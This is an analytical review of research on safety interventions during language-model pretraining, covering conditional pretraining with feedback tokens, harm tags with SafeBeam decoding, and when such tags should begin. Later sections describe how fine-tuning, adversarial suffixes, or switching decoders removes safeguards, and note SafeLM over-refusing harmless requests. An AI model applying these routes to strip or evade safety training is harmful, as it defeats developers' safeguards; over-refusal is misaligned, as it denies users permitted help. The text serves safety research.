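For comparison, a network with random parameters, fine-tuned on the same tasks without pretraining, scored 53.4, and OpenAI's own GPT-2 of the same size scored 76.0. The marked models were within a point of the standard ones, which is about the variation between attempts. On personal data, four of the five feedback methods were also within a point, so the test hardly separates them. On toxicity, reward-weighted regression did only a little better than the network without pretraining. That model used the very large batches, while the personal-data model trained with the same objective used batches of 64 and scored 70.1. This suggests that the training settings, and not only the objective, contributed to the low toxicity-model score.

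Conditional pretraining did less well on code. In HumanEval, a model writes short programs, which are then run against tests. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt passed, first with 10 attempts per problem and then with 100. Standard pretraining led the feedback methods by more than it had on the language tests. Only filtering closed the gap, which it did at 100 attempts. Filtering and both reward-weighting methods matched or beat conditional pretraining.

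The code results also cast doubt on divergence as a measure of ability. Filtering did the most damage on code by that measure, yet it was the only feedback method that kept up with standard pretraining at writing working programs. Conditional pretraining may have been at a particular disadvantage in this test because the researchers put "good" only at the beginning and then blocked both tokens. The model had to write later lines without the markers that nearly every line had in training. The researchers didn't report whether allowing "good" before each line would have helped.

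The marked models also used a somewhat less varied vocabulary than the standard models, as expected when a model imitates only part of its data, but they did not repeat themselves much more. The unlikelihood and reward-weighted models used as varied a vocabulary as the standard model across many texts, but repeated words slightly more within each text. Neither effect was large in absolute terms.

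### Feedback from the start or only at the end

So far, the experiment shows that feedback during pretraining works better than no feedback. To compare it with post-hoc alignment, Korbak and colleagues took the standard models after 50 and 90 per cent of the training text and trained them on the rest with each of the five feedback objectives. These late-feedback models had the same architecture, scorer, total token budget and data order as the fully marked model, so they were a much closer match than a finished assistant would have been.

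Conditional pretraining had lower scores than the best late runs on all three tasks, but the size of the gap varied. The results section calls the scores always better and "typically dramatically better", while the introduction says "equal or (sometimes dramatically) better". The introduction is the safer guide, because the researchers claim a significant gap only for toxicity and personal data, and not for code. They give exact scores for personal data alone:

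| When the model received feedback | Unmarked text | Text with feedback | Misalignment score | Ratio to first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | none | 3.32 billion tokens | 0.0013 | 1 |
| Last half | 1.66 billion tokens | 1.66 billion tokens | 0.0018 | 1.4 |
| Last tenth | 2.97 billion tokens | about 330 million tokens | 0.0023 | 1.8 |

The paper describes feedback during pretraining as "two to three times more effective" than feedback in the last tenth, but the ratio of these scores is only about 1.8. The phrase could be right if "effective" meant the reduction from the standard model's score and that score was between about 0.0028 and 0.0033, but the paper does not define it that way. Korbak repeated both the phrase and the scores in his thesis.

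The paper and the thesis also give the length of the last run as "3.3B tokens", which appears to be a mistake for about 330 million. Only a tenth of the 3.32 billion tokens remained at that point, and Korbak and colleagues give 330 million in their graph captions.

The fully marked model produced one detected item of personal data about every 770 characters, the last-half model one about every 560, and the last-tenth model one about every 430. The count includes the names of people, places and organisations, so many of the items were probably harmless.

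The gap looks larger under hostile prompting. On personal data, the model trained with feedback throughout took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a model given feedback only late in training reached after one. Feedback throughout was always more robust than feedback in the last tenth of training, and Korbak and colleagues say it "tends to be" more robust than feedback in the last half. On code, they again claim no significant advantage.

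### Did timing cause the difference?

In their post, Korbak and colleagues offer an explanation, the Fresh Start Hypothesis, which holds that learning desirable behaviour is easier than forgetting undesirable behaviour. They add that they lack strong evidence for it, and that the resistance to forgetting found in earlier research may not hold when the training objective rewards forgetting.

The hypothesis fits conditional pretraining less well than it first seems to, because the fully marked model also trained on insults from the beginning and learned to write them after the "bad" token. It only avoided learning to produce them by default, without a marker. A late model has to split one writing habit into two, which might be harder than learning the two separately. The experiment did not test this directly, and the models also differed in other ways.

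The most important of these was the amount of feedback. The fully marked model trained on twice as much labelled text as the last-half model, and ten times as much as the last-tenth model. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback", which is different from claiming that feedback works better when it comes early. The falling curves from pretraining support the claim about quantity. If a marked model keeps improving as it trains on more labelled text, then a model with half as much should score worse, even if it has never trained on an unmarked insult.

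The scores for personal data allow a rough check of whether the amount of labelled text could explain all of the difference. Using feedback for the last half of training instead of the last tenth multiplies the labelled text by five, or about 2.3 doublings, and the score falls from 0.0023 to 0.0018. If each doubling lowers the score by a fixed proportion, that proportion is about 10 per cent. One more doubling, to feedback throughout training, should then give a score of about 0.0016, but the actual score was 0.0013.

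Something besides quantity may therefore have helped the fully marked model, but the evidence is weak. The calculation rests on three rounded numbers and an assumed curve, and the researchers report no repeated pretraining runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. Any advantage that quantity doesn't explain could also come from the training setup rather than timing, since both late models were trained with a different setup.

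The training setups differed in batch size and in learning rate, which controls how far each update changes a model's parameters. For personal data, the fully marked model trained at a rate of 0.0005 with batches of 64. The last-half run with the same objective used a rate of 0.0001 and batches of 128, so it received half as many updates for the same amount of text, at a fifth of the learning rate. The researchers had searched separately for good late-training settings, but they describe tuning them by training loss. A learning rate low enough to preserve a model's skill at predicting text may be too low to change what it writes.

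In the toxicity comparison, the full run and the last-half run used the same learning rate and batch size, and their results still differed significantly. This makes it better evidence for an effect of timing than the personal-data comparison, although the text gives no scores for it. In every late run, however, the researchers restarted the learning-rate schedule, as is usual in fine-tuning, while the full run had one uninterrupted schedule.

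Late conditional training was also harder because the two feedback tokens were new to the model. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which it normally learns over the whole of training. The researchers set the embeddings of "good" and "bad" to the average of all the others, plus a little random noise, so the two tokens were almost indistinguishable to the model at first. Both the misalignment score and general ability became noticeably worse during the first 100 million tokens, which is about 6 per cent of the longer late run but nearly a third of the shorter one.

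A developer who introduces tokens late would face the same difficulty, so it is a practical disadvantage of waiting. But it has nothing to do with entrenched bad behaviour, and including the tokens in the vocabulary from the start could avoid it. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the other four feedback objectives need no new tokens, and when used late, none of them matched conditional pretraining either.

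The same scorer labelled the training text and graded the results, which could also have exaggerated the gap. The fully marked model had the most labelled text, so it had the most opportunity to learn the scorer's errors, such as always penalising a harmless word or always missing an insult. Part of its advantage may come from learning these errors rather than from better behaviour. Korbak and colleagues do not report ratings by people or by a second classifier that had no part in the labelling, either of which would have shown how large this part was.

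### The run with early feedback only

A better test of timing would keep the amount of feedback the same and change only its position. One model would see feedback tokens in the first half of training and unmarked text in the second, and another would see the reverse. The model with early tokens should do better if early feedback has a special value, while the model with late tokens should do better if recent training matters most.

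Korbak and colleagues also trained a model with feedback tokens for the first 1.6 billion tokens of training and then continued with standard training, but the main comparison doesn't include it. An appendix plots its toxicity score on the same graph as the run with the opposite order. They give no numbers for it and don't discuss it in the text. Korbak included the graph in his thesis, again without discussion. Korbak and colleagues therefore argue for early feedback without using the run that would test their argument most directly.

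Even this pair of runs would not settle the matter, because the early-feedback run ends on unmarked text that includes insults. A poor score could mean that early feedback has little effect or that later training overwrote it. That run's score at the halfway point would help distinguish the two. It would also be useful to compare the fully marked model's halfway score with the last-half model's final score. At those points, both had trained on about 1.66 billion labelled tokens, but the last-half model had first trained on an equal amount of unmarked text. A worse score for the last-half model would suggest that the unmarked text had done lasting harm, though the two models would be at different stages of their learning-rate schedules.

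### How fair was the comparison to post-hoc alignment?

In a footnote, Korbak and colleagues point out that their late models received far more feedback than was normal in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning budgets they cite would equal 3 to 53 million tokens in this experiment, while the shorter late run used about 330 million. The late models did worse even though, on this view, the design favored post-hoc alignment.

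This is a good reply to the objection that the late runs were too short to be realistic. If more feedback produces better behaviour, developers also have a practical reason to use pretraining, regardless of timing, because it has room for much more feedback. The reply does not show that the same amount of feedback works better early than late.

The comparison also treats a token of fine-tuning data as equivalent to a token of web text, though the two are not equivalent. The late models kept training on the same documents as before, now with labels or weights. A small number of selected answers, or corrections to the model's own output, could change a model more than a large amount of labelled web text.

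Reinforcement learning is the most important omission, since by 2023 it was already a standard part of turning base models into assistants. The researchers tried it on their small models but left out the results because they were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. In the post, Korbak and colleagues add that they concentrated on supervised training because it makes for a more even comparison. Both reasons are sensible, but they mean that the experiment compares conditional pretraining with related objectives applied late in training, not with the method most developers were using. The failure of reinforcement learning here is also weak evidence about the method in general, since PPO had greatly reduced the toxic output of a GPT-2 model in the Quark experiments described earlier.

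The researchers thought that pretraining with feedback would probably need more data than reinforcement learning to produce a usable assistant. They did not claim that it could replace reinforcement learning, but suggested that it might reduce how much was needed afterwards. They did not test this by giving a marked and a standard model the same further training.

The GLUE results show that the marked models could still learn new tasks, since they performed about as well as the standard ones after fine-tuning, but leave open whether their better behaviour survived that training. Korbak explains in his thesis that the fine-tuning changed the parameters of the whole model, not just those of the new output layer that chooses between answers. It could therefore have weakened what the model had learned from the feedback tokens. The researchers measured only how accurately the fine-tuned models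 classified sentences, and did not have them write text again and score it for toxicity or personal data.

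## Do harm tags learned in pretraining survive later fine-tuning?

Korbak and colleagues never checked whether their marked models still behaved better after fine-tuning. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, ran that check on a model about fourteen times as large. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, their model complied with 8.4 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 38.8 per cent for a model with standard pretraining and similar safety tuning. However, they had changed the pretraining data in several ways at once. The harm tag, a marker that appears only in unsafe text, and the decoding method that relies on it together probably account for less than half of the improvement.

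### The training data for SafeLM

The model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text. To find the unsafe web pages, Maini and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate a sample of pages from 0 (suitable for any audience) to 5 (hate speech, violent threats and the like). Two classifiers that were cheaper to run then rated the whole collection, and the researchers kept the higher score for each text.

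Keeping the higher score catches more unsafe text but also causes more false alarms. One scorer that the researchers rejected gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The pair they chose made fewer mistakes, though it still scored some harmless pages too high.

They then had another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite texts with scores from 1 to 3 as podcast scripts, textbook chapters or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. For example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. These rewrites total more than 100 billion tokens. The researchers turned texts with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request and explains why. They also turned these refusals into articles about ethics, which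 they call moral education data.

None of these changes involves a feedback token. The harm tag was a further addition, and the only one that resembles conditional pretraining.

### The tag as a built-in classifier

Maini and colleagues designed the harm tag for the model to predict, whereas Korbak and colleagues made no use of their models' predictions of feedback tokens. Maini's team inserted a token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in unsafe text, with one tag for every 20 tokens, and never inserted it into safe text. Sam and colleagues, whose team included many of the same people, describe the procedure as a 5 per cent chance of a tag at each position.

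Let y be the text so far and τ the tag. The probability that the tag comes next is

p(τ | y) = p(τ | y, unsafe) · p(unsafe | y) + p(τ | y, safe) · p(safe | y)

In unsafe text the tag appears about 5 per cent of the time, and in safe text it never appears, so

p(τ | y) ≈ 0.05 · p(unsafe | y) + 0 · p(safe | y) = 0.05 · p(unsafe | y)

Standard next-token training rewards a model for matching these frequencies. If 60 per cent of the training texts that begin in a certain way are unsafe, a model that fits the data well will give the tag a probability of about 0.03 after that beginning. Multiplying this probability by 20 gives the model's estimate of the probability that the text is unsafe. Developers don't need a separate classifier during generation or a change to the training objective.

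Because the tags can appear anywhere in an unsafe text, including before the harmful part, the estimate predicts whether the whole text will be unsafe, including the part not yet written. This is useful during generation, when a reply may start harmlessly and become dangerous later.

But the estimate could become misleading in a long conversation. By the same arithmetic, a hundred tokens of unsafe text would escape tagging with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. After a hundred tokens without a tag, an ideal model should therefore cut the odds that the text is unsafe by a factor of about 170. Users' prompts contain no tags, and neither does the model's own output unless it generates one. As the conversation grows, the tag probability could fall towards zero simply because no tag has appeared, so a fixed alarm threshold would be unreliable. A real model may draw this inference less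 strictly than an ideal one.

The tag probability also reflects what the scorer classified as unsafe, including its mistakes, as the "good" token did in the earlier experiments. The tag doesn't distinguish degrees of harm, because the developers apply it to every text they classify as unsafe.

### Choosing words with SafeBeam

To use the tag probabilities, Maini and colleagues modified beam search, a decoding method that develops several versions of a text in parallel and repeatedly keeps the most probable ones. Each step of their version, SafeBeam, works as follows:

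1. Extend each of the k current versions with several likely next tokens.
2. For each of the resulting candidates, calculate the probability that the harm tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Of the rest, keep the k candidates that are most probable as text.

Sam and colleagues give the settings as ten versions and 256 tokens. Suppose instead that the search keeps two versions and has four candidates:

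| Candidate | Probability as text | Tag probability | Ordinary beam search | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | keeps | drops |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | keeps | keeps |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | drops | drops |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 | drops | keeps |

SafeBeam discards A and C, which have the highest tag probabilities, and continues with B and D. If it kept only one version, that would be B, even though A is the more likely text.

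The tag probabilities in this example are larger than a well-fitted model would give, because the formula caps them at about 0.05. Dividing all four by ten would give realistic values, equivalent to chances of 60, 4, 20 and 2 per cent that the text is unsafe. SafeBeam would make the same choices, because only the order of the candidates matters. The missing tags don't affect that order either, since all candidates at a given step are equally long and the absence of tags lowers their odds by the same factor.

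Because SafeBeam ranks candidates against each other, it still keeps two when all four lead to harmful text, and it drops two, possibly the best ones, when all four are harmless. It is also slower than ordinary beam search because the model has to process every candidate, including those it then drops, to calculate the tag's probability. If the model generates the tag itself, the reply ends, and Sam and colleagues suggest that a developer could then show a standard refusal instead.

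### Attack success before and after fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate at three stages, with the same tests that Sam and colleagues later used. They tested the base models first, then again after tuning them on 200,000 general conversations and two collections of safety examples, and again after fine-tuning them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The tuning data for every model included safety examples, so the model with standard pretraining is a proper example of post-hoc alignment. A separate classifier evaluated the replies, unlike in Korbak and colleagues' experiments.

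| Attack success rate | Base model | After safety tuning | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining, ordinary decoding | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining, SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The paper compares rates of 44 per cent and 11 per cent for the base models, but the lower figure requires SafeBeam decoding. With ordinary decoding, the changes to pretraining reduced the rate only to 28.8 per cent.

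After safety tuning, all three rates were close to zero, so tests at this point would have given little reason to prefer one kind of pretraining. Fine-tuning on GSM8K then undid much of the safety tuning. The standard model's rate rose about 24-fold, from 1.6 to 38.8 per cent, according to Maini and colleagues' chart, although their text says it nearly quadrupled. The rate for the safety-pretrained models rose from 0.7 to 23.0 per cent, an increase they call "marginal", which is hard to accept.

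The final rates were 88, 80 and 72 per cent of the corresponding base-model rates, in the order of the table. Fine-tuning seems to have removed most of the safety tuning and left each model near the level set by pretraining. The comparison is loose because the base models completed texts while the tuned models answered requests. Still, the result fits what Maini and colleagues call the Outer Onion Hypothesis, which holds that later training can remove risks near the surface of a model's behaviour but has much more trouble removing those learned early in pretraining. On this view, pretraining matters because it determines how the model behaves once later safeguards fail.

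The result also suggests that the harm tag survived fine-tuning. SafeBeam can only help if the tag probabilities still rank unsafe candidates above safe ones, and after fine-tuning on GSM8K the SafeBeam rate was still far below the others. A plausible reason is that the tag was already very improbable in mathematical text, so training on such text did little to change how the model uses it. Refusals are more vulnerable to fine-tuning, because every example trains the model to answer directly. Maini and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require measuring how well the tag probability separates safe from unsafe text before and after fine-tuning.

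SafeBeam uses the tag, but it also changes how tokens are chosen. In Sam and colleagues' settings, ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones, while SafeBeam searches for probable text without randomness. Plain beam search without the tag might therefore lower the attack success rate somewhat, but neither team includes it in the comparison. The judge is also instructed not to count vague or very short replies as successful attacks, so a decoding method that made the model's replies less coherent would score as safer.

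### What each change contributed

To separate the effects of the data, Maini and colleagues trained models on successively richer mixtures and measured each one after GSM8K:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Safest data only (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest data and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% (text) or 23.0% (chart) |
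| Full method, with harm tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Training on the safest data alone made the model more compliant than training on everything. Maini and colleagues explain that a model with no exposure to unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. This result bears on the choice between tagging text and removing it, which a later section covers. However, it comes from only one pair of models, which differed by five points, and Maini and colleagues don't report how much these rates vary between pretraining runs.

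Adding rewritten text to the safest data lowered the rate by 10.2 points, and adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5. Adding moral education then brought it to 20.0 per cent according to the paper's text, or 23.0 according to the chart beside it. The chart is probably right, since its figure matches the main results for safety pretraining with ordinary decoding. Either way, the paper's claim that moral education "brings the largest gain" is wrong, because it lowered the rate by at most 5.1 points.

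The final step, from 20.0 or 23.0 per cent to 8.4 per cent, comes closest to measuring the harm tag's effect. It accounts for 11.6 to 14.6 points of the total 30.4-point improvement, or roughly 40 to 50 per cent. The changes to the data account for the rest.

Even this step changes several things at once. The model saw the tag in pretraining, received extra tagged examples during instruction tuning, and used SafeBeam instead of ordinary decoding. It may also have trained on different text. The earlier mixture contained unsafe pages only in rewritten form, but the tag marks raw pages that the scorers had rated unsafe. If the researchers put such pages back to tag them, some of the improvement could come from exposure to the pages themselves.

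The attack success rate of a tagged model with ordinary decoding is missing. It would show whether the tag changes the model's default behaviour or only provides a signal for SafeBeam. Sam and colleagues later tested tagged models with both decoding methods and found that including the tags from the start of pretraining helped mainly with SafeBeam. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, which separated safe from unsafe text more cleanly when the pretraining data had included tags. So the tag seems to make the distinction clearer inside the model, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will write safe text.

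The public version of SafeLM doesn't help answer this question. The checkpoint's name on the research group's Hugging Face page, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists rewriting, refusals and moral education but not the harm tag. Other researchers who test this model are therefore probably testing the data changes and not the tag. Maini and colleagues' project page lists the training code as forthcoming.

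### What the safeguards cost in usefulness

A model can reach a low attack success rate by refusing almost everything, so Maini and colleagues also tested their models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Safety pretraining did not make the model less helpful on these. The model trained on the mixture with rewritten text, refusals and moral education averaged 42.9 per cent on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 42.8 per cent for the model trained on raw data. Its mathematics score was lower, at 4.7 per cent compared with 7.0, but models of this size solve so few of the problems that the difference may mean little.

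Neither test covers SafeBeam, which more obviously threatens usefulness because it discards half the candidates at every step. Sam and colleagues tested it on ordinary requests. Under SafeBeam, models tagged from early in pretraining refused somewhat more often than those tagged from later on, but a larger share of their remaining replies were helpful. An independent comparison in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) is less favourable to the data changes. SafeLM refused so many harmless requests that it scored about 13 on a test of following instructions, against 27 for a baseline model with a sixth as many pretraining tokens.

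### Tags in pretraining against tags in instruction tuning

Maini and colleagues also compared a model that had harm tags in pretraining with one that had standard pretraining and received the tag only during instruction tuning, as some other researchers had proposed. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the first complied with about 8 per cent of harmful requests and the second with about 30 per cent. They conclude that "post-hoc alignment methods do not amount to unlearning".

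This is weaker evidence for tagging early than it appears, because the two models almost certainly differed in more than when they received the tag. The 8 per cent matches the result for the full method, which includes the rewritten text, the refusals, the moral education data and SafeBeam. In the next experiment, which varies how often the tag appears, Maini and colleagues state that they used their usual data changes throughout. The late-tag model had standard pretraining on raw data. The gap of about 22 points therefore includes the effect of the data changes, which lowered the attack success rate by 16 to 19 points without any tags.

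Adding the tag in instruction tuning lowered the rate for raw data from 38.8 to about 30 per cent, a reduction of a little under a quarter. If late tagging had the same proportional effect on a model with the improved data, it would lower that model's rate from 20.0 or 23.0 per cent to between 15 and 18 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for early tagging. On this rough estimate, the late-tag model would be about twice as compliant as the early-tag model, rather than four times as compliant, as the published comparison suggests.

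The estimate depends on an untested assumption and on the late-tag model's decoding method, which the paper doesn't specify. If the model used ordinary decoding, SafeBeam would account for part of the remaining twofold gap. To isolate the effect of the tag's timing, the researchers could have pretrained a model on the improved data without tags, added the tag in instruction tuning, and decoded its replies with SafeBeam.

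The early-tag model also saw tagged examples during instruction tuning, where Maini and colleagues mixed in 10 per cent tagged completions so that the model would keep interpreting the tag correctly. The experiment therefore compares tagging at two stages with tagging at one, which is not quite a comparison of early with late tagging. The early-tag model also saw far more tagged text in total, the same problem as in the experiments of Korbak and colleagues.

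The tag still worked after a round of training on mathematics, but that training came soon after a refresher with tagged examples. Maini and colleagues didn't run the harder test of whether a tag learned only in pretraining would last through ordinary instruction tuning and then mathematics. A developer may not mind, because repeating some tagged examples takes little extra training. But the result then supports using both stages, and is weaker evidence of what pretraining can achieve alone.

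### How demanding is the test?

One round of fine-tuning on school mathematics is a fairly severe test of a safeguard compared with other harmless data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on GSM8K weakened the safety training of Llama 2, and other work which found that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats were among the most damaging kinds of harmless example. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened refusals in two other models, one of them with 8 billion parameters. The collapse that Maini and colleagues observed is therefore not unique to their small model.

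Fine-tuning on other harmless data can also damage safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports an attack success rate above 52 per cent after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples from general instruction data, even when the examples were those that conflicted least with the models' safety training. The models and test requests were different, so this figure can't be compared with the 38.8 per cent for GSM8K, but it is a reason to test SafeLM on more than one dataset. General instructions are also much closer than mathematics to the text in which refusals occur, so they might disturb the tag more.

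*RefusalGuard* found that fine-tuning on harmful data weakened refusals more than fine-tuning on GSM8K did, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites a case in which 340 adversarial examples removed GPT-4's safeguards. Maini and colleagues didn't fine-tune SafeLM on harmful data, but the formula for the tag probability suggests how an attack might work. Someone could train the model on harmful text without tags, which would gradually make the tag improbable in harmful text too. The differences in tag probability that SafeBeam uses to rank candidates would then be meaningless.

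An attacker who has the model's parameters doesn't even need to do this. SafeBeam is part of the program that runs the model, not the model itself, so switching to ordinary decoding removes it. The 8.4 per cent therefore applies best to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers and keeps control of the decoding. For a model that anyone can download, the 23.0 per cent with ordinary decoding is more relevant, and even that was measured after harmless training.

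## When in pretraining should the tags begin?

The best time to introduce harm tags seems to depend on the decoding method used with the finished model. In January 2026, Sam and colleagues compared models whose safety interventions began at different points in pretraining. With SafeBeam, the decoding method that drops candidates with a high tag probability, models complied with the fewest harmful requests when the interventions began at the start of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, a somewhat later start tended to work better. However, the tags always began alongside other data changes, and an earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so the evidence about the tags themselves is indirect.

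### Four starting points

Like SafeLM, each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The interventions also came from Maini and colleagues. They were refusals, moral education texts and rewritten versions of harmful pages, plus harm tags in one of the two series of runs. The interventions began after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the training tokens, or never.

| Start of interventions | Safe-only text first | Text with interventions afterwards |
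|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 600 billion tokens |
| 20% | 120 billion tokens | 480 billion tokens |
| 60% | 360 billion tokens | 240 billion tokens |
| 100% (never) | 600 billion tokens | none |

Each model trained only on data rated safe until its interventions began. The 100% model therefore trained only on filtered data, unlike a model with standard pretraining. Sam and colleagues compare starting with safe data to human learning, in which people often learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies.

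A developer who adds tags late would normally start from a model already trained on raw web text, including unmarked abuse. None of these models were trained that way, so the 60% model had few behaviours from harmful text to unlearn by the time tags appeared in its data. The experiment therefore can't test the Fresh Start Hypothesis of Korbak and colleagues, which concerns how hard it is to forget undesirable behaviour. It may also make a late start look better than it would be in practice.

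The 0%, 20% and 60% models all trained with the interventions for the last 240 billion tokens, but differ in how much safe-only text came first. No model received the interventions early and then continued without them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects of early safety training last through a long stretch of ordinary pretraining.

### The best start under each decoder

Sam and colleagues tested the models at the same three stages as SafeLM: as base models, after instruction tuning, and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. They also attacked the models with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters added to a harmful request.

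| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | about 20% (text); 0% or 20% (caption) | 0% |
| With a hostile suffix | little difference | 20% or 60% |

The paper plots the attack success rates but doesn't state them in the text. Because the 0% and 100% models repeat two of the earlier SafeLM settings, the SafeLM results after GSM8K roughly indicate the range, from 43.8 per cent for safe data alone to 8.4 per cent for the full method with SafeBeam. The interventions clearly made a large difference, but these figures don't show how much a developer would gain by choosing 20 per cent over 0 or 60.

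For ordinary sampling after GSM8K, the paper's text recommends starting the tags after roughly 20% of training, while the figure caption says that the model benefits from a start at "0% or 20%". A later summary favours 20% or 60% for ordinary sampling in general. All three include 20%, but the disagreement suggests that the differences between starting points were small or uneven.

They may also be partly due to chance. For ordinary sampling, the shaded bands on the graphs show how much the results varied over five rounds of sampling. SafeBeam involves no random sampling, so its results have no bands. The bands don't include variation between pretraining runs, which could easily matter when comparing models trained on nearly the same data. Repeating the runs would take a lot of compute, since each one used 32 H100 processors for six or seven days, or roughly 5,000 processor-hours.

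According to the abstract, earlier interventions generally produce more robust models. The SafeBeam results on ordinary harmful requests fit this, but under ordinary sampling, starting at 0 per cent was not the best choice for base or instruction-tuned models.

### Hostile suffixes

In the suffix attack, an algorithm called GCG started with a row of x's and changed it over 500 steps to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure". Under ordinary sampling, the start time made no noticeable difference to how well the attack worked. Under SafeBeam, models trained on safe-only text for the first 20 or 60 per cent of training before receiving the interventions were significantly more robust than the model that received them from the start.

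This is hard to reconcile with the other SafeBeam results. If tagging from the start makes the model most reliable at identifying unsafe text, SafeBeam should be able to use that ability against a hostile suffix too. The suffix may change the tag probabilities as a side effect, and change them more in the 0% model. The tag probabilities under attack would help check this, but Sam and colleagues don't report them.

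The attack was also not designed to evade SafeBeam. The search optimized for an agreeable opening but not for a low tag probability. An attacker with access to the parameters could search for a suffix that achieved both, which might change the ranking of start times again.

### Refusals and general ability

Starting early did not seem to make the models less capable. The interventions reduced scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning only slightly, and Sam and colleagues describe earlier starts as mildly beneficial on average. They credit this to the quality of the synthetic text. The result somewhat eases the worry that safety data would disrupt a model that hadn't yet learned the basics of language, at least by the end of a full training run.

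Under ordinary sampling, the 0% and 20% models also complied slightly more often with harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. This is a milder test than SafeLM's, which used harmless requests about sensitive subjects. A model could do well on Alpaca and still refuse a question about the history of poison gas.

The abstract's claim that earlier interventions caused no increase in over-refusal doesn't hold for SafeBeam, given the extra refusals noted in the previous section. Sam and colleagues suggest that the remaining replies were more often helpful because early training had tied the tag more closely to text that really is unsafe. But the share of helpful replies can also rise without any improvement in the replies, if the model refuses requests it would otherwise have answered badly. Suppose one model refuses 5 of 100 requests and answers 74 of the other 95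 helpfully, while a second refuses 10 and answers 72 of the other 90 helpfully. The second has a higher share of helpful replies, 80 per cent against 78, even though it gives fewer of them.

### What the probes measured

Sam and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to separate web pages that GPT-4o-mini had rated safe from pages it had rated unsafe. They trained the probe on 500 pages of each kind, using the final layer's activations at the last token.

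The measure was AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen unsafe page above a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An earlier start raised the AUC slightly without tags and more with tags, where the 0% models had the highest scores. Earlier layers showed similar trends with weaker separation. In the middle layer of the base models, the plotted scores lie between about 0.66 and 0.71, so the probe often ranked a safe page above an unsafe one, whatever the start time.

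The improvement in the final layer is close to what training on tags would produce by itself. A language model calculates the probability of the tag τ after a text y as

p(τ | y) = exp(w_τ · h) / Σ exp(w_v · h)

where h is the list of final-layer activations at the last token (after a rescaling in some models), w_v is the list of output weights for token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. To make the tag likely in unsafe text and unlikely in safe text, training has to shape h so that the weighted sum w_τ · h tends to be higher for unsafe text. The probe then looks for a weighted sum that does the same job, using closely related labels.

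The probe shows that the models learned something about the tag, and that more or earlier tagging strengthened what they learned. It is weaker evidence that the models became safer, because the 0% models had the best-separated activations but not the lowest attack success rates under ordinary sampling. A more direct test for SafeBeam would classify the pages using the tag probability itself.

### Why might timing matter?

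Sam and colleagues offer two explanations, which they leave for future work to test. For ordinary sampling, they suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge first. Safety data that arrives too early might interfere with this learning and teach only shallow rules. If it arrives later, the model could connect it to concepts it has already formed, and its effects could be harder to remove by fine-tuning.

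There is little support for this in the capability results, since the models with early interventions learned general skills at least as well. The fine-tuning results don't add much. If safety training lasts longer when it builds on established knowledge, the 60% model should have held up especially well after fine-tuning on GSM8K, but both the text and the caption indicate that earlier starts worked better.

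For SafeBeam, the suggested explanation is that tagging from the start reinforces the link between the tag and unsafe text throughout pretraining, which makes the tag probabilities more reliable. This is plausible, but it depends as much on the amount of training on tags as on its timing, because a model that trains on tags for longer gets more practice at predicting them.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) mentions another possibility, that timing effects in language models might resemble critical periods in vision, which are early stages of development when experience has an unusually lasting effect. A critical period at the start of pretraining would favour starting the tags at 0%. This would fit most of the SafeBeam results, but it would not explain why later starts do better under ordinary sampling.

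### Timing or amount?

The 0% model trained on two and a half times as much text with interventions as the 60% model, so differences between them could come from quantity rather than timing. Korbak and colleagues' 2023 experiment had the same weakness. Sam and colleagues acknowledge it but reply that the main effects are "not monotonic" in the number of intervention tokens, meaning that more of them did not consistently make a model safer. They conclude that timing matters as well as total quantity.

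For ordinary sampling, this reply rules out the simplest explanation, in which every extra token of safety data helps. It doesn't rule out quantity altogether. Let s be the fraction of training completed before the interventions start, and q the share of intervention data in the mixture after that. The total amount, in billions of tokens, is

A = 600 · (1 − s) · q

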